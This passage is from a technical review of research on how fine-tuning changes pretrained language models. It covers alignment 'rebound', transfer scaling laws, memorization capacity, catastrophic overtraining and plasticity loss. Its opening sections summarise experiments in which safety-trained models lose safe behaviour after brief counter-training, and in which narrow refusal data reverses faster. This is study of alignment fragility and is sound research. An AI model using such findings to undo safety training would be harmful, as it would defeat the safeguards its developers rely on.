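To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, which were favourable film reviews in one task and safe answers in the other. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up below those of models with less. The decline was steep at the start and later levelled off, which the team attributes to the model coming close to its pretraining distribution.

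The same pattern appeared when the negative examples came first, and when the second stage used DPO, a preference-based method. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model whose developers released versions from different points in a 3-trillion-token training run.

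These trends do not follow from the theorem. In the paper's formulas, each token of the perturbation changes γ₂, the fit to the alignment data, by an amount roughly proportional to 1/|D₁|, where D₁ is the pretraining text. Ten times as much pretraining text should therefore make the fit change about a tenth as fast, but in TinyLlama the initial decline was faster after more pretraining. When k is large, the change in γ₂ does not depend on the size of D₂, so the theorem also does not predict a faster fall after more positive examples.

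The experiments also show that the first change took little data. If a film review has about 300 tokens, 10,000 reviews contain about 3 million, a millionth of the tokens in TinyLlama's full pretraining run. Fine-tuning on sets of this size clearly changed what the models wrote, though the reviews would be barely noticeable if pooled with the pretraining data.

### Later tests

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation of rebound in which the amount of pretraining data plays no part. They follow P, the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest version, an answer is a single token and training on one token does not directly alter the scores of others. A training step then changes P in proportion to P(1 − P) times the sum of two forces:

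drive = Σ p(i) · [a(i) − b(i)]

rebound = −P · Σ a(i)² + (1 − P) · Σ b(i)²

Here p(i) is the frequency of answer i in the new data, a(i) is the share of the model's probability on aligned answers that goes to answer i, and b(i) is the same share for the other answers. The drive and the rebound are the two parts of the token force, which is actual minus predicted. The drive comes from the new data, and the rebound comes from the model's current predictions. The pretraining distribution does not appear in the formula.

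Suppose P is 0.9 and the model spreads its unaligned answers evenly over ten tokens. The rebound force is −0.89 if the model always refuses with the same token, and −0.08 if it spreads its refusals evenly over ten tokens. The formula thus implies that habits learned from narrow data should be easier to reverse.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to answers in many styles. Compared at the same level of safety, models trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behaviour faster, even when the second stage used general instructions unrelated to safety. Ji and colleagues' theorem has a term for the size of a dataset but not for its variety.

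In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a model towards some behaviour, reversed the training until its score was back near the baseline, and then repeated the original training. The longer the original training had lasted, the faster the model relearned. After the reversal, the model still gave the original training text a higher probability than the base model did. In one safety run, the average log-probability per token was −1.371 for the base model and −1.039 for the reversed model with the longest original training. A model that had returned to its pretraining distribution would not have shown this difference. The researchers consider their findings compatible with elasticity, but conclude that a pull towards pretraining cannot account for this dependence on training history.

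The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and assumes that the way training on one text affects the model's predictions on another stays fairly stable. The experiments only check whether behaviour moves in the direction the formula predicts, which it did across three model families and three random seeds. They do not measure the forces in real models.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts from elasticity and gives it the best direct support among these later tests. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen from 15,000 by the size of the gradient each produced. Examples with the largest gradients left the models closer to their pretrained versions, and further from the original chat models, than examples with middling gradients did. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the KL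 divergence from the pretrained model was 0.51 with the largest gradients and 0.68 with middling ones, and the divergence from the chat model was 0.14 and 0.06. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 with the largest gradients and 0.18 with middling ones, and the divergence from the chat model was 0.25 and 0.17.

Both models moved towards their pretrained versions, although after the same training LLaMA was still much closer to the chat model. The examples with large gradients were mostly questions with very short answers, where a chat model would normally write at length. Training on short answers might make a model more like its pretrained version even if it has no special tendency to return to it.

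Bach and colleagues also checked whether the large gradients pointed from the chat model's parameters back to the pretrained ones. They compared only the 1,000 parameters that alignment training had changed most in each part of the network they examined. The correlations with gradient size were between 0.18 and 0.41 in the final layer and close to zero in the middle layers. Bach and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They did not vary the amount of pretraining data, so their results cannot confirm that the pull toward the pretrained parameters grows with that amount.

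### An exact result about divergence

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a firmer result for the penalised form of reinforcement learning, in which the optimum is the pretrained distribution multiplied by exp(r/β). For any prompt, the average reward gained by moving from the pretrained model to this optimum is

gain = β · [KL(new from old) + KL(old from new)]

This follows from taking the logarithm of the optimum and averaging it under each of the two distributions. In the tea example, the two divergences were 0.5 and 0.625 bits, or 0.78 nats in total. If that change were the optimum for some reward, the average reward would have risen by 0.78β.

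A developer who wants a given gain at a given penalty must therefore accept a specific amount of change in the model's outputs. The result is exact and needs no assumption about Pareto distributions. But it only relates reward to divergence, and does not give the number of training examples needed to produce that divergence.

### How much a model can store

Another family of results limits the amount of information a model can hold. A model with a finite number of possible parameter settings can distinguish only that many datasets. If it has to recall N facts perfectly, and each fact is one of T equally likely values, then

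log₂(number of parameter settings) ≥ N · log₂ T

Storing the birth cities of a million people takes at least 7.6 million bits if each city is picked at random from 200. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a more general bound that allows for imperfect recall and for names the model also has to learn. Ignoring small terms, their bound implies that a model with 8-bit parameters can store at most 8 bits per parameter.

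The more famous figure of 2 bits per parameter was measured rather than proved. Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million invented people. They counted only the information in the names and attributes. After 1,000 exposures to each person, mostly in varied wording, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. LLaMA-style and Mistral-style models came close to the same figure.

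The amount a model stores per parameter depends on how often it encounters each fact. With 100 exposures, it fell to about 1 bit. It also depends on the rest of the training data. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored 20 times less of the useful information at 100 exposures, but only 1.3 times less at 1,000. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

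At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for the attributes of roughly 290 million invented people, at about 47.6 bits each, ignoring their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. However, they did not train a model of that size, and the estimate extrapolates their trend to a model 14 times as large as their largest.

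Other methods give different constants. Morris and colleagues, in *How much can language models memorize?* (2025), used data with no patterns to generalise from, so models could learn it only by memorising. Across hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted this method to two-layer models that had to learn random labels for four-token inputs, and found 0.785 bits per parameter.

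| Measurement | Bits per parameter | At 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| *How much can language models memorize?* | 3.6 | 3.15 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 1.75 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 0.88 GB |
| Song and Ye | 0.785 | 0.69 GB |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two larger estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The constant evidently varies with the task, the network and the training. A low measurement may also mean that training failed to find a better solution that the same network could have held. Counting parameter settings gives a ceiling of 16 bits per parameter, the usual size during training, and all four estimates are well below it.

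### Why a storage ceiling is not a minimum for change

A storage ceiling limits how much information a model can store at one time. It would limit how much the model can change only if training had to preserve everything already stored. Training can overwrite old information, so even a model at the ceiling can learn something new by losing something else.

Some large changes take very little information, since about 20 bits can be enough to switch a model to a hypothesis it already has. But a model with plenty of free capacity may still store a fact in a form it cannot use, as the models trained on one biography per person did.

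Information theory does require the new text to contain whatever the model is supposed to learn from it. The attributes of a million new invented people amount to 47.6 million bits, or about 6 megabytes, which is a third of one per cent of the 1.75-gigabyte ceiling. One short biography of each person would take roughly 70 million tokens, and 1,000 biographies of each would take 70 billion. Both datasets contain the necessary information, and the ceiling can't be used to determine whether the smaller one is enough.

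The amount of information a model can store also doesn't increase with the length of pretraining. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens can store about 0.0014 bits per training token. If stored information were what made a model hard to change, the difficulty should level off once the model was full, rather than grow in proportion to the pretraining data as the counting argument implies.

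How full a model is may still affect how long it takes to learn. Song and Ye measured how many passes over a random dataset their models needed to memorise it, and fitted the results with

passes ≈ 12 · exp(11.1 · f)

where f is the information in the dataset divided by the model's estimated capacity. A dataset that would take up a tenth of the capacity needs about 37 passes, and one that would take up half needs about 3,100. These models started from random parameters, so f describes only the size of the new task, and the fit does not show whether old knowledge slows learning too.

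## How much new data does a pretrained model need to fit a new distribution?

One OpenAI experiment is the basis for most attempts to measure how much new text a pretrained model needs. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) asked how much less Python code a model needs when it has already learned from ordinary text.

They trained models over a 10,000-fold range of sizes on Python until the loss on held-out Python stopped improving. Some models started from scratch, some had first been trained on 24 billion characters of mostly English text, and the rest had first been trained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages.

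The team then converted losses into amounts of data. Suppose a pretrained model reaches some loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python. A model of the same size that starts from scratch will need more Python to reach that loss. The extra amount, D_T, is the *effective data transferred*, or the Python that pretraining saved. When Python is scarce, it follows

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. The constants depend on the pretraining data.

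| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Hernandez and colleagues interpret α as a measure of how close the old distribution is to the new one, with a smaller α meaning closer. The measure depends on the direction of transfer, so going from Python to English could give a different value. They think β depends on the type of network and on the target, since it was the same for both kinds of pretraining.

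### A worked example

Take a text-pretrained model with 40 million parameters and fine-tune it on 300,000 characters of Python, or about 100,000 tokens. Then D_F^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 774, so

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

That is about 475 times the fine-tuning data. A figure caption in the paper gives a ratio of about 1,000 for the same case. The caption's ratio comes from the curves for a single model size, while the formula summarises many sizes, so the formula is probably accurate to within about a factor of two.

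The table below applies the formula to the same model with more Python.

| New Python (characters) | Effective data transferred | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |
| 300 million | 494 million | 1.6 |
| 550 million | 550 million | 1 |

Each tenfold increase in new data raises the inherited amount by only about half, so the new data gradually catches up. The two are equal at

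D_F = (k · N^β)^(1/(1 − α)) ≈ 550 million characters

This is about 2% of the size of the text corpus. After pretraining on the half-code mix, the same model would break even at about 1.2 billion characters.

The break-even figures are extrapolations. Hernandez and colleagues claim that the formula fits well only in what they call the low-data regime, where D_F is at most a tenth of the Python that would bring a model within about 1% of its best possible performance. The inherited data is much larger than the new data in that regime, but not in the last two rows of the table. With more Python, the measurements deviate from the formula, especially for models pretrained on the mix. The curves are very close together there, so a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the amount of data.

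### Help rather than resistance

Effective data transferred (D_T) measures how much the old text helps the model predict Python, so a large D_T means the model needs less new data. Unlike the ratio in the counting argument, the ratio of 475 does not measure the weight of old data against new.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the new data adds. Extrapolated to a single character of Python, it gives an equivalent of about 15 million characters for the 40-million-parameter model. At 300,000 characters, it gives 142 million. On this estimate, 300,000 characters of Python improved the pretrained model as much as nearly 130 million would have improved a model trained from scratch that had already seen 15 million. Hernandez and colleagues make a similar extrapolation for a model the size of GPT-3, which they call relatively speculative. The smallest dataset they used had 300,000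 characters.

The "text" corpus may already have contained some Python. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models performed about as well as the team would have expected if 0.3% of the text had been Python. To check, the team added 0.3% Python to the pretraining data. This should have doubled the effective amount of Python if the corpus had already contained 0.3%, but the amount increased by a factor of 4.5. The corpus therefore probably contained much less than 0.3% Python, and most of the benefit came from other text.

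Code in other languages helped less than the researchers had expected. Making it half of the pretraining data multiplied the amount of Python that pretraining was worth, before any fine-tuning, by only about ten. Model size mattered a lot. With text pretraining, making the model ten times larger helped about as much as giving it a hundred times more Python for fine-tuning. Models trained from scratch on a small fixed dataset soon stopped benefiting from extra parameters, while pretrained models kept improving.

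Fine-tuning on little data also took less compute than training from scratch. On the smallest dataset, pretrained models needed two to five times fewer passes over the data.

### Ossification

Pretraining sometimes hurt performance on Python. The smallest models, with around a million parameters, reached a lower loss when trained from scratch if they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model trained from scratch needed to get close to its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*, and suggest that pretraining can set a model's weights in a way that makes it harder for the model to fit a new distribution.

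This form of resistance was measured in small models given a great deal of new data, which is roughly the reverse of ordinary fine-tuning. The team also used training settings that earlier researchers had chosen for learning natural language from scratch, and tried a few other learning rates only for larger models on small datasets. They say that better settings might have removed the problem, and that large models might behave differently. The choice of learning rate matters because it largely determines how strongly new data affects a model trained on one dataset after another.

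The experiment also can't show whether more pretraining makes ossification worse, because the team did not vary the length of pretraining.

### Adding the length of pretraining

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied both the length of pretraining and the target. The study, from the research organisation Epoch AI, used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, whose developers saved copies of the model throughout a training run of 300 billion tokens. Barnett took 15 of these copies, the earliest from after about half a billion tokens, and fine-tuned each on between 10 and 1,100 tokens from five sources. These were biographies of characters in an invented fantasy world, recent mathematics papers, a statistics textbook, emails from the energy company Enron and the genome of a house cat. Together they made 750 training runs, and the results fit

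L = (A · p^−a + G) · f^−b + E

Here L is the loss on the new text, p is the number of pretraining steps (about 2.1 million tokens each) and f is the number of new tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited new data, and any loss above E is reducible. As pretraining continues, A · p^−a shrinks towards zero, leaving only G in the brackets. Barnett calls G the *transfer gap*. It represents the part of the reducible loss that only new data can reduce, however long pretraining continues.

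The last column of the table follows from b and gives the factor by which new data must grow to halve the reducible loss.

| New text | G | b | E | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy biographies | 2.57 | 0.123 | 0.54 | 280 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.37 | 245 |
| Enron emails | 0.60 | 0.159 | 1.37 | 78 |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 0.228 | 2.68 | 21 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 | 130,000 |

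Most of these factors extrapolate far beyond the 1,100 tokens that Barnett tested, so they describe the slope of the curve rather than how much data training would require. The factor for mathematics papers is especially uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for b allows anything from about 20,000 to more than 80 million. The low slope makes sense, though, because Pythia's pretraining data included many scientific papers, and a few more tokens of the same sort add little.

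Barnett's law lets us check whether the new data a model needs grows in proportion to its pretraining data. For the fantasy biographies, increasing pretraining from 21 billion to 300 billion tokens reduces the new data needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 2.4. If old tokens counted equally against new ones, the requirement would have grown 14-fold. Pretraining on unlimited further data would reduce the requirement by only about another 14%, since nearly all the remaining reducible loss comes from the transfer gap.

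The formula cannot represent harm from pretraining, because its pretraining term can only fall. But the measured loss on the new text also fell smoothly as pretraining continued, for every dataset except the genome.

The genome results were erratic, and Barnett suspects that cat DNA is too unlike the pretraining text for stable training. Despite that difference, the fitted transfer gap is among the smallest. Barnett's explanation is that the genome has little structure for the model to learn, as the high value of E suggests. The gap would also be small for random digits, because a model would only need to learn that any digit can come next. A small G can therefore mean either that the model learned most of what it needs in pretraining or that there was hardly anything to learn.

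These results have other limitations. A dataset of 1,100 tokens is only about 800 words. For the fantasy biographies, a version of the formula without E predicted held-out runs just as well, so these data barely determine E, and the estimates of G and b depend on E. The Enron emails were part of Pythia's pretraining data, so they weren't new to the model.

Barnett estimates that all 750 runs together took about 4.8 × 10^16 arithmetic operations, using the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token. By the same rule, pretraining the model took about 5 × 10^21 operations, roughly 100,000 times as many.

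Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, revise the formula so that pretraining can both help and hinder. They trained small models on D₁ tokens of web text and then on D₂ tokens of code or mathematics, and fitted

L = A · D₁^−α₁ · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

More pretraining still lowers the loss at the start of the second stage through the first power, but it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each increase in new data lowers the loss by less. This form predicted held-out losses better than Barnett's in all eight comparisons. On mathematics, the typical error was 0.0017, against 0.0033 for Barnett's. The difference is small in absolute terms, and it appeared in runs with far more new data than Barnett's 1,100 tokens, so the two results are compatible. More pretraining can lower a model's initial loss on a new distribution and still slow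 its improvement from there. *EvoLM* (2025) also reports that very long general pretraining does not always improve a model's results after training on a specific domain.

A result similar to Barnett's holds for images. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that performance on a new task depends most on the amount of pretraining data, then on model size, and much less on the amount of fine-tuning data.

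### A slow start

All these formulas can fit poorly when the dataset is small. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, or a line that flattens as the loss nears its floor, so it can't describe a curve that starts flat and then gets steeper. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that real fine-tuning curves often have this shape.

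They fine-tuned 30 models of up to 7 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into Chinese, writing headlines for news articles, and following a wide mix of instructions. The datasets started at 200 examples and doubled in size up to 1.6 million, and the team searched for good learning rates and batch sizes. In many cases the loss barely fell at first as they added data. Later it fell faster and settled into the usual straight line. Lin and colleagues call the early part the *pre-power phase*. They describe the whole curve with a "rectified" law:

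L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

D is the number of new examples, and D_l, the *pre-learned data size*, represents what the model already learned about the task in pretraining. With no new examples, the reducible loss is B/D_l, which sets the pretrained model's starting performance (*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, 2025).

If D_l is 100 and β is 0.5, the first 100 examples add 10 to the 100 already in the denominator, which lowers the reducible loss by only 9%. Halving the reducible loss takes 10,000 examples, and cutting it by 91% takes a million. Someone who stopped after 100 examples could easily conclude that they had no effect on the model.

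Both laws have four adjustable constants, but the rectified law's average error was 0.007, against 0.036 for the older power law. The improvement varied widely. For GPT-2 on the instruction data, the error fell from 0.070 to 0.0075. For OPT-6.7B, one of the largest models in the study, it fell only from 0.0026 to 0.0025. That model's slow start had almost disappeared, at least with 200 examples or more. Lin and colleagues found that stronger models generally need less data to leave the slow phase, while harder tasks prolong it.

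The name "pre-learned data" does not fit that pattern very well. If the other constants stay the same, a larger D_l makes the slow phase longer. A stronger model should have learned more about the task in advance, so its slow phase should be longer, yet it leaves the phase sooner. GPT-2, which trained mostly on English, had one of the most pronounced slow starts when learning to translate into Chinese, though it can't have learned much about that task beforehand. The other constants also differ between models, so this isn't an outright contradiction, but it is safer to treat D_l as a fitted constant than as a measure of what a model has already learned. Lin and colleagues noticed that almost all models entered the steeper phase once their loss was below 2.2, but could not explain why. *LENSLLM* (2025) tries to explain the transition theoretically, and attributes the slow phase to the model's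 starting parameters and the early dynamics of training.

In *CLIFF-LEARNING*, Wang, Zablotchi and colleagues (2023) had already found curves that steepen in this way for image classifiers. They focused on the steep part, where each added example helps more than a power law would predict. In one case, a classifier built on a pretrained image model reached human accuracy on a set of small photographs with about a thousandth of the data that training from scratch required.

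A toy example in the paper shows how a good prior can produce such a curve. In the example, an output depends on d inputs, each multiplied by an unknown number, with no noise. A learner that assumes this form can't work out the numbers until it has d examples, and then it can solve for all of them at once. A learner that only compares each new case with the nearest old one improves gradually and much more slowly. Wang and colleagues argue that the steep part gets steeper as the learner's prior suits the task better. But the prior has to suit the particular task, and on photographs of house numbers a similar classifier followed a curve much closer to an ordinary power law.

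Hernandez and colleagues would probably have missed both the slow start and the cliff, because their smallest dataset was already fairly large.

### Changes outside the new text

These laws predict only the loss on the new distribution. A fresh model and a pretrained one can have the same loss on Python but otherwise be very different, since only the pretrained one has also learned English. The laws also don't cover how the pretrained model's predictions on its old text change.

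Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured both sides. The Apple researchers pretrained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from each of 12 kinds of text, and stopped each run where the loss on held-out new text was lowest. One formula describes that loss:

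L_new = A / (N^α · D^β) + E

Another describes forgetting, the rise in loss on the pretraining text. When developers mix in no old data, it is

rise = A′ · D^β′ / N^α′ + E′

Each kind of text has its own constants. The table uses the fitted exponents to work out the effect of a hundredfold increase in new text. (The last column leaves out the small constant E′, which was about 0.05 or 0.06 in most cases.)

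| New text | Fall in reducible loss on it | Growth in forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems | 58% | 7.6 times |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 37% | 4.0 times |
| Wikipedia | 9% | 1.6 times |
| Old books | 9% | 9.1 times |
| Abstracts of medical papers | about 5% | 7.9 times |

Bethune and colleagues found that additional data helps most when the text is unlike the pretraining data, as with mathematics problems. A model already predicts Wikipedia well, so training on a hundred times more of it barely changes either loss.

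Training on more old books or medical abstracts hardly improves the model's predictions on that text, but it increases forgetting by a slightly larger factor than training on more mathematics problems does. The model can therefore keep changing even when its predictions on the new distribution barely improve. Forgetting may grow partly because a larger dataset takes longer to overfit, so the best point comes after more training steps and the parameters have more time to drift.

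Larger models forgot less in every case. They were also pretrained for longer, because the experiments always used roughly the same number of pretraining tokens per parameter, so the results do not separate the effect of model size from that of longer pretraining.

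## Does longer pretraining make a model harder to change?

A model can be hard to change because it is stiff, meaning its predictions on new text barely improve after a given amount of training, or because it is fragile, meaning it learns the new data but loses much of what it could do before. Only stiffness would support the claim that a long-trained model absorbs new data without changing much.

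An approximation in Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, helps to keep the two apart. If fine-tuning moves the parameters a small distance r, the loss on the pretraining text rises by about

rise = ½ · r² · κ

where κ is the curvature of that loss in the direction of movement, or how steeply it climbs as the parameters leave the point where pretraining ended. Parameters that barely move have a small r. A fragile model has a large κ, also called sharpness. If κ quadruples, half as much movement does the same damage.

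### Catastrophic overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining. OLMo-1B is an open model with about a billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that performed best on the fine-tuning task.

The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, but its fine-tuned versions did not. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training assistants, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on a test of instruction following and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*.

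The lower score on instruction following doesn't necessarily mean the model was harder to change, because following instructions also requires general abilities, which the fine-tuning may have damaged. The results were clearer when the team trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images. Scores on the image task kept rising with more pretraining, so the models pretrained for longer were still learning the new task well, but their scores on some of the older text benchmarks fell further after fine-tuning.

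The team found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The larger model might still decline with more pretraining, because it was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the 1-billion-parameter model began to decline at about 2,500. Both ratios are well above the compute-optimal ratio of roughly 20, which gives the best base model for a fixed amount of compute.

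### Progressive sensitivity

The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as token count. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained separate models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run.

They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise raised its perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on web text. They call this *progressive sensitivity*. At first, longer pretraining improved the base model by more than it increased the damage from noise, so the noisy model also got better. Eventually the damage grew faster than the base model improved, and the noisy model got worse. With more noise, this happened earlier in pretraining.

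The noise changes all the models by the same amount and gives them nothing to learn, so this is a fairly direct measurement of fragility. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. When the team instead chose the best learning rate for each 30-million-parameter model, the results depended on the task. With enough pretraining, the fine-tuned models got worse on web text for four of the six datasets, and worse on the new task for two.

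A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can protect a model's old abilities, but it may also prevent the model from learning the new task well. If the best learning rate for the new task falls quickly as pretraining gets longer, the model can keep improving on both the new task and its old abilities. If that rate falls slowly, the old abilities get worse, and if it stays the same, both get worse.

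### A model with one feature at a time

Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a network of two d × d weight matrices whose product has to match a target matrix. The target consists of features with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > …, and the network learns them one at a time, strongest first.

Learning feature n lowers the loss by σ_n². If someone then adds noise with variance γ² to every weight, the new feature also gives the noise another way to do damage. The loss of the noisy network therefore changes by about

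2dγ² · σ_n − σ_n²

If 2dγ² is 2, a feature of strength 5 removes 25 units of loss and adds 10 through noise, so it is worth learning. A feature of strength 1 removes one unit and adds two. Learning it, or any weaker feature, makes the noisy network worse even though it improves the undisturbed network.

Fine-tuning in this model changes the strengths of the features. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the pretraining task and 3 in the new one. If the network has already learned it, fine-tuning moves its strength from 1 to 3, which raises the loss on the old task by (3 − 1)² = 4. If pretraining stopped before the network learned the feature, its strength stays at 0 throughout fine-tuning, and the loss on the old task is only (0 − 1)² = 1.

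In this model, longer pretraining therefore gives fine-tuning more to change, which is the opposite of absorption. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained network can delay the decline, but the network then fits the new task less well. The theory assumes a linear network and two tasks that share features, so it shows how progressive sensitivity can arise, but not that it arises this way in language models.

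### Loss of plasticity

Older research has found that neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn new things, an effect called *loss of plasticity*.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, studied networks that start from parameters already trained on a similar problem. This warm start helped when labelled data was scarce, but with plenty of data the network did worse on unseen examples than one trained from scratch. Shrinking the old parameters and adding a little noise before further training largely fixed this. The result resembles ossification in small language models, where pretraining also hurt only when there was a lot of new data.

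*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports a severe loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning, in networks trained on a sequence of thousands of tasks made from ImageNet photographs. Its remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets selected parts of the network during training. Dohare and colleagues (2024) found that smaller networks lost plasticity sooner in experiments on handwritten digits.

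These results are weak evidence about language models. Most language models are pretrained once, on a broad mixture of text, and much of what they learn is also useful for later text. When an image classifier is switched abruptly from one small task to another, much less of what it has learned is useful for the new task.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, ran a much closer test. They trained language models of 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary, on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language outside the eight. They measured the copy's average loss on held-out Vietnamese during this training and then discarded the copy.

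More pretraining at first made Vietnamese easier to learn, then harder. The two smallest models got worse from the second cycle on, while the 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh. The turning point came later in larger models, at roughly

T = 0.000013 · P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token stretches of training. The table uses the paper's more exact exponent, 0.8269.

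| Parameters | Turning point (tokens) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 23 billion | 4,500 |
| 314 million | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and even within the tested range some models were far from the line. Longer pretraining has helped most at the turning point, so a model just past it still learns Vietnamese better than it did early in pretraining. For the 27-million-parameter model, the formula puts the turning point at about 90 billion tokens, but the model didn't do worse than it had after the first cycle until 320 billion.

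That first cycle was 40 billion tokens, so eight times as much pretraining left the model about as good at learning Vietnamese as before. The counting argument would have it need eight times as much Vietnamese. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call the effect relatively small. The largest improvement was little more than 1.5%, and differences between languages often hid the decline. (Loss falls slowly as data grows, so a small percentage of loss can correspond to a larger percentage of tokens.)

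Three small models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also declined eventually, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. However, some of the decline could come from a worse start rather than slower learning, because the average loss combines how well a model predicts Vietnamese at the start with how quickly it improves.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that their formula roughly agrees with when catastrophic overtraining begins in OLMo-1B. This may be a coincidence, because overtraining hurt OLMo-1B mostly by making it fragile, while their experiment measured how well models learn a new language.

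### Learning-rate decay

Several later papers examine whether overtraining comes from the number of tokens or from how developers train on them. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of it to lowering the learning rate during pretraining.

In simple forms of gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. At that point, the steps are almost too large for training to remain stable. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises this limit tenfold, so training can settle in a much sharper region. Researchers have not proved that language models follow the same rule.

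Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to published checkpoints and measuring the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it. Two of the models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and a decay at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat until the decay and then rose steeply. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point in SmolLM3-3B. Its late checkpoints were also easier to change, in the sense that their internal representations moved further during fine-tuning with the same learning rate and number of steps.

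The timing is good evidence that the decay matters, but Rofin and colleagues do not claim to have proved that it causes the increase in sharpness. Decay also does not explain all the results. All of Springer and colleagues' small models ended with a learning rate of zero, yet the ones pretrained for longer were more sensitive. Those models also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment does not fully separate the length of pretraining from the length of the decay. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used a constant learning rate after a short warm-up for each language, so decay cannot account for the decline they found.

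Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with and without learning rate decay, then searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each one (*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*). The models pretrained without decay had a higher loss before fine-tuning, but afterward they scored slightly better than models from any of the six schedules with decay. The advantage over the best of these was 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points at 8 billion. When they pretrained the smaller model on 2 trillion tokens, the advantage was 0.7 points.

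These comparisons hold the number of tokens fixed. They show that decay makes a model perform worse after fine-tuning, but not that longer pretraining without decay would keep improving that performance.

### Flatter models and stronger weight decay

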